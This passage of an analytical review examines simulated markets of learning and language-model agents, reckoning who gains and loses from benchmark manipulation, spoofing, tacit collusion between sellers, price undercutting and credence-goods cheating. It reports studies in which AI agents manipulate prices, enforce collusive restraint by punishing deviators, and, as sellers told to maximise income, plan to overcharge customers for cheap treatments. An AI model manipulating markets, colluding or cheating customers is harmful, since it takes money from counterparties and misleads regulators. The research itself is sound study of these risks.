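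| **Market surplus** | **−50** |
| Manipulator's benchmark position | +400 |
| **Total surplus, as Shearer and colleagues define it** | **+350** |
| Holders of the opposite position | −400 |
| Everyone | −50 |

The last row equals the change in market surplus, because the two sides of the benchmark contract cancel. So despite its name, total surplus is a worse measure than market surplus of whether everyone together gained. Of the 400 that the opposite holders lose, the manipulator keeps 250 after its trading losses and the ordinary traders get 100. The remaining 50 is lost because the manipulator's odd prices lead to trades that leave the asset with people who value it less.

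Shearer and colleagues found this pattern in three kinds of market, with the manipulator pushing the benchmark up or down. They didn't simulate those holding the other side of the contract, so their loss is inferred from the contract, but the inference is safe if somebody has to pay what the manipulator receives. A borrower whose interest rate follows the benchmark could be one of them. The ordinary traders are best placed to notice the strange prices, but they have no reason to object because they profit from them.

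The manipulator in this version follows fixed rules. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, added strategies learned by deep reinforcement learning and reported the same result for both totals. A learned agent rewarded for the combined value of its trades and its benchmark position has the same incentive as the rule-based one. Testing whether it harms the traders it deals with would show no harm, because those traders gain.

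### Speculators who lead trend followers

These simulations date from 2017 to 2022, and their agents were simple. Byrd's learner had six actions and represented the market with seven yes-or-no conditions. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) gave a trading agent control of a language model that could post to a social media feed which other traders read. The agent therefore had a way to influence traders who never look at the order book.

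Other recent work studies agents that plan ahead and manipulate prices with real trades. Dou and Goldstein's research with Yan Ji, which Knowledge at Wharton covered in October 2026, simulates informed speculators in a market with positive-feedback investors, or trend followers. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes how the speculators learn that an asset has become more valuable, buy together until the price is well above the new value, and then sell as the price comes back down. They do this without communicating.

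Suppose the asset's value rises from 100 to 104 and the speculators drive the price to 110. A trend follower who buys at 110 and sells at 104 loses 6 a share. An investor who was already selling may get 110 for something worth 104, and one who had to buy pays 6 too much. The speculators' buying makes the price more accurate until it reaches 104, as the insider's does in Kyle's model, and less accurate after that. Much of their profit comes from the rise above 104, which reflects no information about the asset's value.

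*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) explains why this manipulation is hard to coordinate. Once the price is far above the value, each speculator has a reason to sell before the others. If the price never gets that high, the others can do little to punish a speculator who departs from the strategy. The trained agents overcame this difficulty with rules that react when the price crosses certain thresholds. They settled on the strategy when trend following was strong. The model also contains arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited money to do it with, and the amount they have matters, as it does in predatory trading.

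Goldstein reports higher volatility and more fragile prices but doesn't give profits and losses for each class of trader. The trend followers clearly provide some of the speculators' profit, but it isn't known whether they lose more than the speculators gain, as Byrd's readers did. Goldstein argues that such experiments carry over well to real markets because an algorithm can't distinguish a laboratory from a market. That is a good reason to expect the speculators to behave the same way in real markets, but a weaker reason to expect it of the trend followers, who might stop following trends that keep losing them money.

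*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Zheng, 2026) compared three kinds of learned agent in a pilot with hourly cryptocurrency data: one rewarded for manipulation, one for rational arbitrage and one for following the crowd. The manipulators produced the fewest but longest episodes of market stress. The study measured only stress, liquidity and volatility, so it can't show who paid for the manipulators' returns.

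### When traders stop using the order book

In both spoofing models and the benchmark model, some bystanders gain from the manipulation, but it can still harm even them. Wang and Wellman found that prices followed the asset's underlying value less closely when a spoofer was present. Anyone who relies on the price to value collateral or decide on an investment then has a worse estimate, and none of these simulations measures the resulting harm. A manipulated benchmark has a similar effect outside the market. Shearer and colleagues give the example of banks that lend at rates that don't reflect their customers' risk because LIBOR is wrong.

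The bystanders' gains also depend on the victims keeping the same strategies. Wang and Wellman let the traders choose their strategies again with the spoofer in the market, until none could do better by switching. Fewer traders then read the order book, although some still did in most markets. Their total surplus was generally lower than without the spoofer, but the effect was ambiguous in larger markets where traders had very poor information about the asset's value.

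The traders who ignore the order book lose their advantage once traders can switch strategies. All the traders in the model draw their private values from the same distribution and choose from the same strategies, so they switch until every strategy in use has the same average payoff. When the traders' total payoff falls, those who ignore the order book therefore do worse on average than they did before the spoofer arrived, just like those who read it.

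Traders who stop reading the order book protect themselves from spoofing, but their reading had been useful to others. Without a spoofer, markets in which traders could use the order book generally had higher surplus and more accurate prices than markets in which they couldn't. An exchange could make spoofing pointless by hiding the book, but that would probably be worse than the spoofing, since even with a spoofer present, markets with some readers generally produced more surplus than markets with none. Wang and Wellman suggest looking for ways to read the book that make traders harder to fool. In early tests, traders who gave more weight to recent orders, including recent cancellations, were less easily misled.

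## Several learning agents in one market: competition and collusion

A lone market maker can keep most of the value it adds to a market. A second one has to win customers from the first, usually by offering better prices, unless the two learn not to compete. How much other traders share in the gains therefore depends on the number of profit-seeking agents and what each is rewarded for.

### From one market maker to four

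Wah and colleagues, whose four-trader example showed how a market maker can raise total surplus, also simulated full markets with one, two or four market makers. Each market maker posts offers to buy and sell at a fixed spread around its estimate of the asset's value. Instead of having agents learn, Wah and colleagues searched for equilibria, combinations of strategies in which no investor or market maker could do better by switching. They simulated each combination they examined at least 20,000 times. Capable learners might end up near such an equilibrium, although investors here could choose from only 13 trading strategies and market makers from only seven.

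The 30 environments differed in the number of investors (25 or 66), how often they returned to trade, how long the market stayed open, and how much values varied. Wah and colleagues measured the market makers' profit and the investors' surplus, including private values. A single market maker always made a profit, and total surplus rose in all but four comparisons. Many environments have several equilibria, so the effect on investors can depend on which ones we compare. By the published figures, investors gained in 13 environments and lost in six whichever equilibria we compare, and could gain or lose in the other 11.

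Investors had little to gain from a market maker when they could already trade well among themselves. In most of the markets where 66 investors returned often, they reached over 89 per cent of the best possible total without one, so a market maker's profit there tended to come from the investors.

Competition between market makers had a much clearer effect. Wah and colleagues tested two market makers in seven environments and four in two, always with 25 investors. In every case, investors did better with two or four market makers than with one or none. These are the results for one environment, with ranges where there are several equilibria:

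| Market makers | Investors' surplus | Makers' combined profit | Total | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,616 | | 5,616 | |
| One | 5,701–5,797 | 852–961 | 6,563–6,734 | 512 |
| Two | 6,549–6,946 | 196–568 | 7,117–7,142 | 64–128 |
| Four | 6,664 | 452 | 7,116 | 128 |

The lone market maker raised the total by about 950 to 1,120 and kept 84 to 91 per cent of the increase. Two market makers raised it by about 1,500 and kept 13 to 38 per cent. Increasing the number of market makers from two to four did not clearly help investors in this environment. In the other environment with four market makers, the market makers made no profit and investors did even better.

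Investors can lose to a single market maker even when it narrows the spread. In one environment with 66 investors, the market maker earned 3,279 and the investors lost 976, although the typical spread was narrower than without a market maker. Wah and colleagues suggest that better information explains losses of this kind, because the market maker updated its offers ten times as often as the average investor returned to the market. Studies of learned market makers often report spreads but not customers' payoffs, so their results should be interpreted with some care.

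### A market maker rewarded for its rival's losses

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025) used PPO to train several market makers in a market where customers' orders arrive at random and the mid price moves randomly, unaffected by trades. The first, agent A, learned to make money while another program chose difficult market conditions. Two rivals then each trained against a fixed copy of A. One was rewarded for its own profit, and the other only for reducing A's reward, which is A's profit minus a penalty for holding inventory.

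Wang and colleagues report the market makers' profits and spreads. Only customers and market makers trade, so by the cash identity the customers' combined loss, measured from the mid price, equals the market makers' combined profit.

| Market makers present | A's profit | Rival's profit | Customers' loss | Average spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 506.5 | | 506.5 | 4.96 |
| A and a profit-seeking rival | 192.7 | 274.6 | 467.3 | 4.62 |
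| A and a hostile rival | 81.5 | 261.0 | 342.4 | 4.01 |

The hostile rival took business from A by quoting much closer to the mid price, and ended up with 84 per cent of all trades. A's profit was 111 lower than against the profit-seeking rival, and the hostile rival earned 14 less than the profit-seeking one. Customers saved the whole 125. The combined total for market makers and customers did not change, because the market makers filled nearly every customer order in all three cases. Wang and colleagues instead treat the market makers' lower combined profit as a sign that hostile competition destroys value.

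A real firm whose profit fell from 506 to 81 might exit the market, leaving customers with a single market maker again. The simulation can't show this because A stays in the market no matter what it earns.

Adding a competitor didn't always help customers. When Wang and colleagues paired the profit-seeking rival with a copy of itself, the two earned 441.6 together, slightly more than the 437.3 that one earned alone, and the average spread was slightly wider. The researchers found no evidence of collusion between market makers in the pairings they examined. A simpler explanation is that neither copy had trained against the other, so both kept the quotes they had learned to use against A. In this simulation, a lone market maker receives practically every order, however wide its quotes are within the permitted range. Because customers can't refuse a bad price, all the market makers look more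 profitable than they would be in practice.

### A market maker with better information

In Wang and colleagues' market, customers gained what one of the market makers lost, and this was visible in the spread. A market maker can also do better than its rivals without much visible change in their spreads. *Spreads Don't Price a Rival Market Maker's Information* (Oberle, Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) studies a market where buyers outnumber sellers when the price is about to rise, and sellers outnumber buyers when it is about to fall. A market maker that can predict a rise can avoid adverse selection by making its offers to sell less attractive, leaving those buyers to others.

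In the main version, three market makers learn by PPO, and one of them receives a private signal about where the price is heading. Background offers at a fixed distance from the mid price compete with all three. Oberle and colleagues varied how often the signal was right and trained ten sets of agents at each level of accuracy. They then tested each set on 1,000 episodes and measured the three market makers' payoffs.

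| | Signal right 55% of the time | Signal always right |
|---|---|---|
| Informed market maker's payoff | 46.9 | 94.5 |
| Each uninformed market maker's payoff | 45.3 | 39.3 |
| Informed market maker's spread | 2.564 | 2.290 |
| Uninformed market makers' spread | 2.616 | 2.586 |

The informed market maker gained 47.6, while its two rivals lost 12 between them. Most of the remaining loss probably fell on the background offers, which took the harmful orders that the informed market maker avoided. Oberle and colleagues do not report a payoff for these offers, and subtraction would give only a rough estimate because the market makers' payoffs include an inventory penalty that nobody receives.

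Uninformed market makers do better by shifting both quotes in the direction the informed rival's quotes suggest than by widening their spreads. Widening would protect them if their customers were better informed, but the informed rival also quotes better prices, so a wider spread would lose them harmless orders as well. Oberle and colleagues tested this by replacing an uninformed market maker with simple rules. A constant spread earned 24.2 less than the learned strategy. Widening the spread whenever the rivals' quotes pointed strongly in one direction cut the shortfall to 18.2, and shifting both quotes that way cut it to 4.5.

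In another version, the background offers moved away from the mid price after losing money. As the rival's signal improved, the uninformed market makers received more harmful orders but did not widen their spreads in response. The overall level of spreads did rise, from about 2.6 to 2.9, and the uninformed market makers' payoffs roughly doubled. Competition from the background offers affected them far more than the rival's information did.

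A regulator watching their spreads would therefore see almost no sign that one market maker was profiting at others' expense. Oberle and colleagues suggest watching the distribution of profits and the quality of trades instead. They caution that the learned strategies are not an equilibrium, since a differently trained agent could earn 12 to 25 more if it replaced an uninformed market maker. But that agent's spread did not respond to the rival's information either.

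### Two sellers with the same deadline

The agents described so far gained by taking business or information from one another, but two sellers of the same asset can both gain by competing less. Economists study this with the Almgren–Chriss model, in which a trader must sell a fixed quantity by a deadline and each sale lowers the price.

Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution*, put two such sellers in one market. Each has 100 units to sell in ten steps, starting at a price of 10. If they sell a total of *V* units in a step, both sell at the previous mid price minus 0.002*V*, and the mid price falls permanently by 0.001*V*. Each seller's cost is its implementation shortfall, measured against the starting price.

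When both sellers use the same schedule, selling *v*₁ to *v*₁₀ units, the cost to each is

10 + 0.003 × (*v*₁² + *v*₂² + … + *v*₁₀²).

Equal slices again give the smallest sum, so two sellers who trade by TWAP pay 13.0 each. This is the Pareto-efficient schedule, meaning that neither seller can do better without making the other worse off. But each is tempted to sell early, before the other's sales have pushed the price down. In the Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its own schedule alone, both start with about 19 units and finish with about 4. These are the costs of the two schedules, calculated from Koulouris and Campajola's formulas:

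| First seller | Second seller | First seller's cost | Second seller's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal slices | Equal slices | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Sells early | Equal slices | 12.0 | 14.3 |
| Sells early | Sells early | 13.7 | 13.7 |

Each seller has lower trading costs if it sells early than if it sells in equal slices (TWAP), whatever the other seller does. But when both sell early, both have higher costs than if both had used TWAP. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which TWAP is the cooperative choice.

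Koulouris and Campajola trained pairs of selling agents with a form of Q-learning and measured both sellers' costs. Agents that observed the current price, the time and their own remaining units ended close to the Nash costs. Redesigning the network to make more use of the current price had little effect on this result. When the agents could also use past prices and their own past sales from the episode, both sellers in many of the ten pairs ended with costs below Nash. These agents sold more slowly than in the Nash schedule but faster than TWAP, and training them for up to 60,000 episodes did not close the gap.

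Memory helps because a seller can infer the other's sales from prices. If the price has fallen by 0.05, the two have sold 50 units between them, so a seller that has sold 30 can work out that the other has sold 20. Remembering the price after every step also lets it infer when those sales took place. This works so well here because the simulation has almost no random price movement. In a real market, one extra unit would move this price by one basis point, and ordinary trading could easily hide that.

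A low cost doesn't prove that the sellers cooperated. Koulouris and Campajola also trained agents that chose their whole schedule in advance and couldn't react to each other. In a variant where only a seller's own orders affect its immediate price, these agents had lower costs than the Nash cost. But their schedules almost exactly matched the Nash schedule of the original game, so they had apparently learned the competitive strategy for that game instead of the variant, and it happened to be cheaper for both sellers.

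If each seller pays 13.0 instead of 13.7, whoever buys the 200 units pays about 1.3 more in total. The model has a formula for the price but doesn't include these buyers, so a study that measures only the two sellers will record cooperation as a pure gain. We can't tell how much worse off the buyers are, because part of the discount may compensate them for taking on risk, and slower sales may be easier to absorb.

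### Punishing a seller who sells early

The agents' low costs would be more likely to last if selling early provoked a response that made it unprofitable. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, tested this with ten pairs of PPO agents that could use the episode's history. In all ten pairs, both sellers paid less than the Nash cost.

The researchers first trained a new agent against a fixed copy of the average learned schedule. It found a cheaper way to sell, so each seller could gain by deviating if the other did not react. They then forced one of the original sellers to make the new agent's first trade and let both sellers choose their own trades afterwards. The other seller responded by selling more over the next few steps and less later. Its early sales lowered the price while the first seller still had units left.

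Koulouris and Campajola measured the effect of this response by repeating the deviation with the second seller held to its usual schedule. In every pair, the response cost the deviating seller more than it had gained by deviating, whichever seller deviated. Punishing the deviation cost the second seller almost nothing on average, although it could have earned more from nearby schedules that harmed the first seller less.

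This is good evidence that the agents discourage at least one kind of deviation. The 10,000 successful tests the researchers count amount to about 20 distinct cases (ten pairs with two roles each), because each pair behaves almost identically in every episode. The tests cover only a single deviation at the first step, again with almost no random price movement. Koulouris and Campajola say that future work should try more noise, more agents and other deviations.

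### Language-model traders with inside information

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, applied a similar test to language models trading in a version of Kyle's model that repeats over many periods and has two informed traders instead of one. The two can earn more if both order less, because each one's orders worsen the other's price. As a cartel, they would order 25 per cent less in total than if they competed, and earn 12.5 per cent more.

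For each test, Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to trade more aggressively for a period, and compared its rival's next order with the original. A rival that enforced the cartel would respond by trading more aggressively too. Traders instructed to punish did so, but the other language models did not. In the 24 tests of uninstructed models where traders could see each other's orders, no response was significantly above zero.

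Some traders earned cartel-like profits anyway. One small model trained against copies of itself made 1.15 times the competitive profit, but it just ordered as many units as the asset's value in its prompt. With the amount of noise trading in that market, each of two traders would have ordered 1.41 times the value if they competed and 1.06 times if they formed a cartel, so ordering the value itself looked like collusion. With half as much noise trading, competitors would each have ordered 0.71 times the value, and the same rule would have looked unusually aggressive. The model also traded the same way when it had no rival.

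Traders that used tabular Q-learning showed restraint for another reason. Random noise sometimes made aggressive orders lose money during training, so the learners gave up on them too soon. Rivals didn't respond when a trader deviated from this restraint, and deviating would have been profitable.

Whether anyone enforces the restraint makes no difference to what the other parties lose while it lasts. Who those parties are depends on how the market maker sets prices. In most of Tran and Yu's tests of language models, the market maker keeps the price rule that suits two competing traders. The noise traders' expected loss depends only on this rule and on how much they trade, so a cartel can't increase it. The market maker pays instead. If it adjusted the rule until it broke even again, the loss would pass to the noise traders. With the numbers from the earlier Kyle example, the expected profits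 in dollars are:

| | Two competitors | Cartel, fixed price rule | Cartel, adjusted price rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed traders together | +943 | +1,061 | +1,000 |
| Noise traders | −943 | −943 | −1,000 |
| Market maker | 0 | −118 | 0 |

Tran and Yu acknowledge that a trading cartel in their main tests would gain at the market maker's expense. If the market maker could adapt, most of that extra profit would disappear, and the rest would come from customers who take no part in the informed traders' competition.

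Whether restraint is enforced matters more for what a regulator should do. Restraint that comes from a fixed rule or a training error might disappear when the market changes or the firm retrains its model, whereas a threat of punishment gives each trader a reason to keep holding back. A regulator can't tell the two kinds of restraint apart from profits. In a pricing game that Tran and Yu also studied, some pairs of trained models charged the same prices and earned the same profits, but only some of those pairs would have made a price cut unprofitable.

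### When both sides want a higher price

Agents can collude without punishing each other when they already want the same thing. Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Handshake*, show how this could happen between a market maker and a taker, the trader who buys from it and sells to it. Both own some of the asset, and both try to increase the market value of their cash and holdings. The market maker decides how strongly trades move the price, and the taker decides how much to trade.

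Suppose the taker and the market maker each own 100 shares at a price of 10. The taker buys one share from the market maker at 10.10, and the purchase raises the market price to 10.10. Neither makes anything on the trade itself, but both are 10 better off at the new price. Trading profits in earlier sections summed to zero because the final value of a share did not depend on who traded, but here the trade changes the price at which both agents value their shares.

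Foscari and colleagues define overpricing by comparing the market price with the path it would have followed if trades had no effect on it. They prove that agents that gradually adjust their strategies to increase their wealth will reach strategies that produce lasting overpricing, as long as each adjustment makes enough progress on average. In small simulations, learning agents moved toward strategies in which purchases raise the price and sales barely affect it.

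The incentive disappears when the agents' holdings sum to zero, as they do in a prediction market, where every bet has someone on the other side. If one agent owns 100 shares and the other owes 100, a 10-cent rise in the price earns the first $10 and costs the second $10.

Both the market maker and the taker gain wealth in the model, but it includes no other traders, so it can't show who loses. The gains exist only on paper until the maker or taker sells to an outsider, who would overpay. Foscari and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept and do not predict that real prices would rise forever. They leave out forces that might stop the rise, such as traders who short overpriced assets.

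### Sending orders to the dealers with better prices

A trading venue can't see what its dealers are trained to do, but it can decide which of them receive its customers' orders. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When and How Order-Flow Interventions Work After Dealers Adapt*, tested whether a venue can use this to lower customers' costs when dealers have learned to keep their spreads wide. Because a wide spread may also be reasonable compensation for risk, their rule uses recent public prices to estimate when the risk is low. The venue announces in advance how strongly it will favor dealers with narrow spreads, then sends those dealers more orders.

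The simulated market has ten learning dealers. Without an intervention, each receives a tenth of the orders on average, whatever it quotes. During an intervention, a dealer whose quote beats the other nine by three ticks (the smallest price steps) can receive about half. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that sharing orders equally when there is no intervention weakens ordinary competition. The intervention can therefore improve competition more in this market than in one where customers already look for the best price.

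The dealers can change their quotes once they learn the rule, so Wu and colleagues let them retrain before measuring the results. They compared interventions in low-risk periods with the same interventions at random times, starting each comparison from the same trained dealers, and repeated this with 20 independently trained groups of dealers. They mainly measured how far from the mid price customers traded in low-risk periods.

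Good timing reduced this cost in all 20 groups, by an average of 0.040 ticks, which is small in a market where dealers quote between one and seven ticks from the mid price. This figure covers only the benefit of timing the interventions well and excludes whatever customers gain or lose from having interventions at all. The rule depended on dealers being able to respond to it. Low-risk costs rose when Wu and colleagues showed the dealers an out-of-date announcement, and when they gave each dealer the orders that another dealer's quotes had attracted.

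Customers who traded in high-risk periods paid more under the well-timed rule than under random timing. Wu and colleagues calculate that the rule is worthwhile only for a venue that weights costs in low-risk periods more than 1.38 times as heavily as costs in high-risk periods, so a venue that weights them equally would do better to intervene at random.

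## Language-model firms competing for the same customers

Language models trading in Kyle's model can affect one another only through the price of a single asset. Companies also advertise, develop products and buy inventory, so a competitor can change what a company spends as well as what it sells.

### Eight companies and one pool of customers

In *CEO Arena*, eight language models each run an identical company for 500 simulated days. Every company starts with $500,000 in cash and some inventory, and sells the same three products at initial prices of $40, $75 and $135. Once a week, each model can change its prices, advertising, inventory levels, product development, customer service and capacity. It can see its own accounts and public prices, but it can't see its rivals' accounts or send messages to its rivals. Its only goal is to finish with as much money as possible, counting leftover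 inventory at its liquidation value. A company whose cash falls below zero goes bankrupt.

The companies compete for about 690 potential purchases a day. The simulator gives every offer a weight that rises with quality, service and advertising and falls with price. It also gives a weight to buying nothing, and each option's chance of being chosen is its share of the total weight. Suppose buying nothing has a weight of 1 and each of the eight companies has one offer with a weight of 0.5, for a total of 5. Each company then gets 10 per cent of the potential purchases. If one company cuts its price and its weight rises to 1, its share rises to 18.2 per cent. Of the extra 8.2 percentage points, 6.4 come from the seven rivals and 1.8 from people who would otherwise have bought nothing.

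To measure a model's effect, Yan and colleagues run the market with all eight models, then again with a fixed-rule manager running that model's company. This manager keeps the initial prices, restocks to fixed levels, spends $175 a day on development, advertising and service, and never reacts to anyone. It tied with one other policy for best in a separate search of 24 fixed policies. The random seed and the seven rivals stay the same, though the rivals can adapt. Doing this for every model under three seeds took 27 simulated markets.

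### Similar profits, opposite effects on rivals

The table gives the average change in returns when each model replaces the rule manager, in thousands of dollars.

| Model | Model's own return | Seven rivals together | All eight companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +131.55 | −221.22 | −89.66 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +116.36 | +350.33 | +466.68 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +23.28 | +133.64 | +156.92 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +13.62 | −97.82 | −84.20 |
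| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −53.09 | +108.87 | +55.78 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −54.96 | −518.29 | −573.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −327.00 | −131.05 | −458.05 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −460.22 | −179.67 | −639.88 |

Sol and Astra, both from OpenAI, gained similar amounts. Sol's rivals lost about $1.68 for every dollar Sol gained, while Astra's rivals gained about $3 for every dollar Astra gained. With all eight models present, the companies together lost money under every random seed, so Astra made their combined loss smaller.

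Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro each earned about $54,000 less than the rule manager would have. Gemini's rivals did better than they would have beside the rule manager, but V4 Pro's rivals lost more than nine times as much as V4 Pro did. Sonnet and Doubao also lowered both their own returns and their rivals'. A company can therefore do its competitors a lot of harm without profiting from it, and checking only profitable agents for harm would miss three of the five models that hurt their rivals.

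### Why rivals gained or lost

Astra's rivals did better even though they sold less. On average, their combined revenue was $437,000 lower than when they competed with the rule manager, but their spending was $793,000 lower. Part of that saving came from needing less stock for the lower sales. At the initial prices, stock costs about 64 cents per dollar of sales, so selling $437,000 less saves about $280,000 on stock and loses about $157,000 in gross profit. The rivals saved the other $513,000 or so on everything else, including advertising, development and stock they would not have sold.

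Sol attracted more than twice as many additional customer orders as Astra. By the same calculation, Sol's rivals lost about $384,000 in gross profit and cut their other spending by only $200,000. Sol took more business from its rivals than Astra did, and those rivals saved less.

Yan and colleagues looked for the reasons in the models' private notes, decisions and accounts. Under every seed, DeepSeek V4 Flash spent $150,000 to $320,000 less on innovation when Astra was in the market. Sonnet spent more on development and innovation when Sol was in the market. Doubao copied V4 Pro's prices and sometimes added a further discount, which probably reduced its margins.

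These explanations are hypotheses. The researchers chose which pairs of companies to examine after seeing the results, and they did not test the explanations, for example by preventing Doubao from seeing V4 Pro's prices. A plausible explanation can mislead, as one of Doubao's results shows. Under one seed, Doubao finished $151,000 worse off with V4 Pro in the market than with the rule manager. With the rule manager, it spent nearly all its cash on stock and went bankrupt on day 110, still holding stock worth $151,610. With V4 Pro, it survived until day 304 but had almost no stock left. Its revenue and spending differed between the two markets by almost the same amount, so nearly all the apparent harm comes from the value of the unsold stock.

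### How reliable the effects are

Three seeds is a small sample for effects this variable. Yan and colleagues also ran one seed two more times, and the results changed because the models made different decisions. These are the changes in the seven rivals' combined return, in thousands of dollars. The figures for the repeats are sums of the published effects on each rival.

| | Seed 11 | Seed 29 | Seed 47 | Seed 11, first repeat | Seed 11, second repeat |
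|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | +366 | +519 | +167 | −168 | +313 |
| Sol | −333 | +197 | −528 | −347 | −320 |

Astra's effect on its rivals is more favorable than Sol's in every column, although the sign of each model's effect varies. The evidence that the two models differ is therefore stronger than the evidence that Astra always helps its rivals or that Sol always harms them.

The effects of one model on one particular rival are much less certain. The average effect over these five runs was larger than its standard deviation in only four of the 56 such pairs. About five pairs would meet that threshold by chance if no model affected any other and the runs were independent with normally distributed noise.

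The results also depend on which manager replaces the model for comparison. For seed 11, Astra's average effect on its rivals was +$170,000 compared with the rule manager but −$152,000 compared with a manager that never changes its initial policies. Sol's was negative in both comparisons, at −$333,000 and −$354,000 respectively. The effect on rivals had the same sign in both comparisons for five of the eight models.

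None of these figures include customers' gains. If Doubao matches a $5 discount on a product that sells 50 units a day, it earns $250 a day less from those sales and its existing customers save $250, so the harm to Doubao is a transfer to them. If Sonnet spends an extra $100,000 on development that wins no customers and improves nothing they care about, the money is wasted. *CEO Arena* records both as losses to a rival. Its formula for customers' choices assigns a value to every offer, so researchers could estimate customers' gains from the existing runs, though they would have to decide whether being swayed by an advertisement counts as a benefit.

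### Undercutting a slower learner

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler market, in which two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one gets every customer. The number of customers does not depend on the price, so prices only divide a fixed surplus between the sellers and their customers. This makes it easier to see who gets the money.

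A language model competed against four standard learning algorithms in turn, adjusting its prices every 25 periods using a summary of its own results. It earned 71 to 72 per cent of the two sellers' combined profit over 2,000 periods. The model learned to charge less while the algorithms were still trying out high prices.

Suppose the goods cost $1 to supply, the slower learner charges $1.60, and 100 customers each buy one. The language model charges $1.50, wins all the customers, and earns $50. The learner loses the $60 it could have earned, which equals the model's $50 profit plus the $10 the customers save. How much the algorithms lost depends on who would have competed with them in the model's place, so it can't be worked out from the model's share of profit alone.

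In the same market, two language models that saw each other's past prices and set a new price every period kept prices well above cost, at their customers' expense. When both saw only summaries of their own results, prices fell almost to cost. A rival can also profit at the expense of a slow language model. An algorithm called coin betting, which also saw its rival's prices, stayed just below the high prices of one such model and took 71 per cent of the profit.

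### An energy market where the price kept rising

A pure transfer also appears in *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026). Ten households with solar panels sell electricity to ten without them. The grid company buys electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and sells it at 20, so any price in between is better for both households than trading with the grid company. In each of 100 rounds, buyers and sellers submit prices, and matched households trade at the midpoint between the last successful bid and the last successful offer.

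With GPT-5-mini making all the decisions, the price rose from about 14 cents to 18, above the predicted equilibrium of 15. At 14 cents, a buyer saves 6 cents per unit and a seller earns 4 cents more than the grid would pay. At 18 cents, the buyer saves 2 and the seller earns 8 more. The amount traded stayed high and stable, so the buyers lost what the sellers gained. The buyers still paid less than they would have paid the grid.

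Lotfi and colleagues say that sellers kept asking for more because a buyer's alternative was to pay 20 cents. But a seller's alternative was to accept 10 cents, so buyers could have pushed the price down by the same reasoning. Since both sides used the same model and the market was symmetric, the sellers' success probably stems at least partly from how the model behaves in each role.

Households that learned by trial and error tested many unrealistic prices early on, so fewer trades went through in the first 40 rounds or so. As they learned, sellers gained, mainly because more trades succeeded, while buyers' gains stayed about the same. The price settled at around 16.5 cents. Language models avoided the early lost trades but left buyers worse off by the end.

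The totals count only the households. If the grid company would otherwise have bought at 10 cents and sold at 20, the 10-cent difference that the households share comes out of its revenue. The households and the company together gain only to the extent that local trading reduces the grid's costs.

### Trades that never happen

Other language-model traders lost much of the available surplus by bargaining too hard. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 1962 experiment with language models in place of people. Eleven buyers value a good at between $0.75 and $3.25, and eleven sellers have costs in the same range. In equilibrium, six pairs trade at $2.00. The maximum total surplus is $7.50 a round.

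GPT-5.4 achieved between 36 and 67 per cent of that total, depending on the round. In the worst round, the traders left an average of $4.80 unclaimed. They usually improved their offers one cent at a time and rarely accepted one until the gap between buyers' and sellers' offers had almost closed. Many rounds ended before enough of them had traded, and more time might have allowed more trades. Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved 58 to 83 per cent, and GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest of the three models, did best with 79 to 91 per cent.

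The average price did not reveal the lost surplus. In the first round, GPT-5.4's trades averaged exactly $2.00, as theory predicts, but the traders achieved only 47 per cent of the possible surplus. Someone using the average price to check whether buyers or sellers were exploiting each other would have seen nothing wrong.

This experiment shows profits lost through missed trades more than profits transferred between traders. Every trader in a given market used the same model, so it can't show whether a stubborn trader would profit among more flexible ones. GPT-5.4 mini's sellers did concede in smaller steps than its buyers. More than 90 per cent of the sellers' improvements were one-cent cuts, while nearly 40 per cent of the buyers' improvements were larger than 25 cents. Prices averaged $2.13 to $2.33, so sellers got more of the surplus, as they did in the energy market.

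### Sellers who know more than their customers

Withholding information can cause both kinds of loss. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates a service like car repair, where only the seller knows what is wrong. Four customers can each choose among four sellers, all played by GPT-5.1. A customer's problem is equally likely to be small or big, and solving it is worth $10. A cheap treatment solves only small problems, and an expensive one solves both kinds.

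| Problem | Treatment | Value to customer | Cost to seller | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Cheap | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Small | Expensive | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Big | Expensive | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Big | Cheap | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The table omits the price because it only moves money from the customer to the seller. If the problem was small, charging for the expensive treatment after providing the cheap one is therefore just a transfer. If the problem was big, the cheap treatment also destroys 6 dollars of value.

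A customer who stays away gets $1.60. If all four customers stay away, the total is $6.40 a round, compared with an average of $24 when every seller is honest. In markets that lasted one round and had no rules against cheating, customers bought only from sellers instructed to maximize the combined payoff. Most of the possible surplus was lost because the trades did not happen.

In markets that lasted 16 rounds, prices fell, and almost all customers were buying by the fourth round. Sellers instructed to maximize their own income still nearly always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the high price. Erlei and Meub ran two versions of these markets. In the one where customers could recognize sellers from earlier rounds, sellers earned $100 over the 16 rounds and customers earned $55. In the one where they couldn't, sellers earned $84 and customers earned $160. Nearly all sellers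 planned to cheat in both versions, so combined earnings probably differed so much because of how many customers happened to have small problems. Across the two versions, combined earnings averaged about $12.50 a round, close to the $12 expected if every customer gets the cheap treatment.

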